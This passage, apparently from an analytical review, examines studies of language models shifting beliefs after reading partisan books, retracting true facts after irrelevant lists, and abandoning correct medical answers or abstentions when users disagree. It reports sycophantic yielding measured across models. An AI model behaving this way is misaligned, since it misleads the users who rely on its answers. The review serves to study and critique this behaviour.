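If the models had been weighing evidence, facts should have changed their beliefs much more than endorsements did. Only Claude 4 Sonnet clearly showed this difference, and DeepSeek changed slightly more often after endorsements. I think many of the changes were therefore spurious, though a persuader told to cite famous supporters may also have included an argument.

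The reading experiment used 51 survey questions about politics. The models read works by conservative and progressive authors, up to 80,000 words at a time. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, and the other five models changed between 6.7% and 18.4%. The answers moved towards the politics of whatever the model had just read.

Some of these changes could also be legitimate, since a book may contain facts that bear on gun control or abortion. But a reader who knows that a book presents one side should discount it. A simple check, which Geng and colleagues did not report, is to vary the order of reading. Under conditionalization, two pieces of evidence lead to the same probability in either order, so a model that reads a progressive and a conservative book and ends up agreeing with whichever came last fails the check.

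Geng and colleagues tested whether the relevant passages caused the shifts. In three conservative works, they blanked out the sentences most similar in meaning to each of ten survey topics. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full text, and still changed 90% after they removed the 200 most relevant sentences. They attribute the shifts to the broader framing of the text. However, Grok 4 also changed 76.7% of its answers after reading only the ten most relevant sentences, so a small amount of relevant text also had a large effect. Their method, as they acknowledge, measures similarity of wording and meaning, so it could miss an argument about gun control that never mentions guns.

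P-StaT provides a cleaner case of spurious change. Dies, Maynard and colleagues ran this test on 21 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. They asked each model whether a statement such as "The city of Surat is located in India" was true, false or neither, then asked again after a list of 100 statements about other things. Some lists were about invented places such as Norminsk, and others came from fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. The *retraction rate* is the share of true statements that the model accepted without the list but not with it.

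| Median retraction rate, by content of the list | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names that resemble real ones | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented names that resemble fictional ones | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Claims from fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Only claims that are true in the fiction | 0.17 | 0.29 |

Nothing in these lists is evidence about Surat, so the retractions are spurious by the definition used here. Models were more likely to retract statements with rare words, technical terms or ambiguous names, such as Lima, which is also a city in Ohio.

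The design leaves some doubt about what the models were doing. A hundred claims about nonexistent places might suggest that the questioner is playing a game, which could make "neither" a reasonable reply. The retraction rate counts "neither" and "false" alike, so it does not show whether a model has become unsure about Surat or denies the fact. "True" was also always option a, so a list that made the models less likely to choose the letter a would look like a loss of belief. Shuffling the options and rewording the question would separate these explanations.

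Dies and colleagues also report retraction rates below 0.08 when they used a probe instead of the models' answers. In this version, the model never processed the list. The researchers retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled "true" and applied it to the same activations as before. The low rates therefore show that retraining the probe changed its output little, not that the model's internal beliefs are more stable than its answers.

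### Changing an answer because somebody disagrees

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, tested 17 models on medical questions. A model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. If it chose correctly, each later turn offered another wrong answer, without any argument, and the model could keep its answer or switch.

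On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-5.2 ended with the right answer on 89.8% of questions, compared with 90.5% when it saw all the options at once. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.5% to 80.0%, and the average over all 17 models fell from 57.4% to 41.0%.

The average may be misleading, because three of the models probably did not yield to the suggestions at all. Qwen 3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all finished at about 6% on MedQA and about 13% on the two other sets. A model that chose at random between sticking and switching at each turn would finish at 6.25% after four turns and 12.5% after three, and these are the usual numbers of wrong options in MedQA and the other sets respectively. I suspect that these models mishandled the stick-or-switch prompt, because a model that defers to the user would switch more than half the time, and one that recognises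 the answer would switch less than half the time.

The models in this study had to answer without reasoning first, and *Room to Reconsider* (2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. Most studies of disagreement count only the right answers that a model abandons. *Room to Reconsider* also counts the wrong answers that it corrects, and the balance between the two depends on how long the reply may be. A remark such as "are you sure?" contains no information about the question, but if the model has room to reason, the remark can prompt it to check its answer and find a mistake.

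The rate at which a model changes its answers also depends on both how far a remark moves the model and how firmly the model held its answer before. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates the two. Suppose one model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 and another gives it 0.55, and a remark halves the odds for both. The first falls to 0.90 and keeps its answer, while the second falls to 0.38 and changes it, even though the remark had the same effect on both. According to that paper, training after the initial stage mostly changes how firmly a model holds its answers, which may explain why studies disagree about whether such training makes models more deferential. A builder can control for this by comparing models on items where they started out equally sure.

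### Whether "I do not know" survives pressure

Few studies test whether a model's "I do not know" lasts, and fewer also test whether it ends when it should. Another experiment by Guo and colleagues comes closest to testing both. The model first had to choose between a wrong answer and "None of the above". If it correctly chose "None of the above", the next turn offered either another wrong answer or the right one. This measures how often the model wrongly abandons "None of the above" and how often it wrongly keeps it, from the same starting position.

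| | Exam questions: adopts a wrong answer | Exam questions: misses the right answer | Hard published cases: adopts a wrong answer | Hard published cases: misses the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 6.9% | 20.1% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 8.0% | 53.0% | 5.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38.5% | 8.2% | 59.7% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.5% | 50.2% | 21.6% | 48.3% |
| Average of 17 models | 36.3% | 34.3% | 47.7% | 29.4% |

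The two Llama models show why a builder needs both rates. The smaller one switches from "None of the above" to a wrong answer less than half as often as the larger one, so it would look better in a test of resistance alone. But it also misses the right answer about half the time.

Harder questions mainly increased the spurious changes. GPT-4o still adopted nearly every right answer suggested to it on the hard questions, but it also adopted more than half of the wrong ones. It was less able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones on these questions, and it defaulted to accepting them.

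Models switched away from "None of the above" more readily than from a right answer. After being offered every wrong option for an exam question, GPT-5.2 kept "None of the above" in 69.5% of cases, compared with 89.8% for right answers. Guo and colleagues report that offering the options one at a time reduced abstention on these questions by 32.4 points on average. That figure is unreliable because the baseline columns in their tables of abstentions and right answers are identical.

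"None of the above" also differs slightly from "I do not know", because a model that chooses it is claiming that the options so far are wrong, and may be fully confident of that. The right answer in this test came without any evidence, so the model had to recognise it from what it had learned in training. A model could not have learned the code for the robot's door that way. An experiment closer to the keypad case would use made-up facts, so that the model has to rely on the technician's message.

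Models sometimes abstain more often when a user presses them for an answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models search results that did not settle a question, along with different hints. When the assistant had confidently given an answer in an earlier turn, abstention fell by 31.9 points for Gemma and 6.7 points for gpt-oss. When a user insisted on an answer, abstention rose by 41.3 points for gpt-oss and 21.1 points for Qwen3.5. The user asked the model to confirm a claim, and the reply "I cannot confirm that" counts as abstaining. Because the speaker and the wording changed together, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the insistence from that of the request to confirm.

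A model's own earlier answers can have a similar effect even when nobody is pressing it. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in conversations of one to nine turns that ended with the same question. The model became worse at abstaining on that question when the earlier ones had answers, but its abstention stayed steady or improved slightly when they had none. A robot that has just answered ten questions about the building may therefore be more likely to invent a code for the eleventh, so the builder should test "I do not know" late in a conversation as well as at the start.

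### Whether reducing one error increases the other

Developers can train a model not to yield to users by fine-tuning it on examples in which a user is wrong and the model keeps its answer, but this can teach it to distrust users even when they are right. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested models fine-tuned this way on 1,000 cases in which a model's first answer was wrong and a simulated user suggested the correct one. The models accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections.

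Prompting a model to reason step by step had the opposite result. LLaMA 2 accepted 75.2% of the valid corrections but did poorly at resisting false ones, because it tended to find reasons for whatever the user had suggested. The paper's own method, SMART, uses reinforcement learning to train the reasoning. Models trained this way resisted false suggestions well and accepted between 64.8% and 79.6% of the valid ones, depending on the model. So reducing one kind of error need not increase the other by the same amount. However, the users in this test gave no evidence for their corrections. A model that agreed with everybody would also have accepted every valid correction, so the acceptance rate is meaningful only when compared with the rate for false suggestions.

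*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) offers some evidence about why the two errors are linked. It reports that yielding to a user and learning from useful information in the context rely on partly overlapping components inside a model. A developer who suppresses those components may make the model less responsive to context in general. The paper proposes no universal rule for how much a model should change its beliefs. Bayes' rule would determine that in principle, but in ordinary conversation nobody knows the model's starting confidence or how informative the speaker is.

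A builder can often say how informative a speaker is. For example, the technician is nearly always right about codes, while a visitor who is guessing between C1 and C2 is right half the time. Training examples should then come in pairs with the same words, "the code is C1", once from each speaker. To do well on both examples, a model has to use the information about who is speaking, because becoming more stubborn or more agreeable won't be enough.
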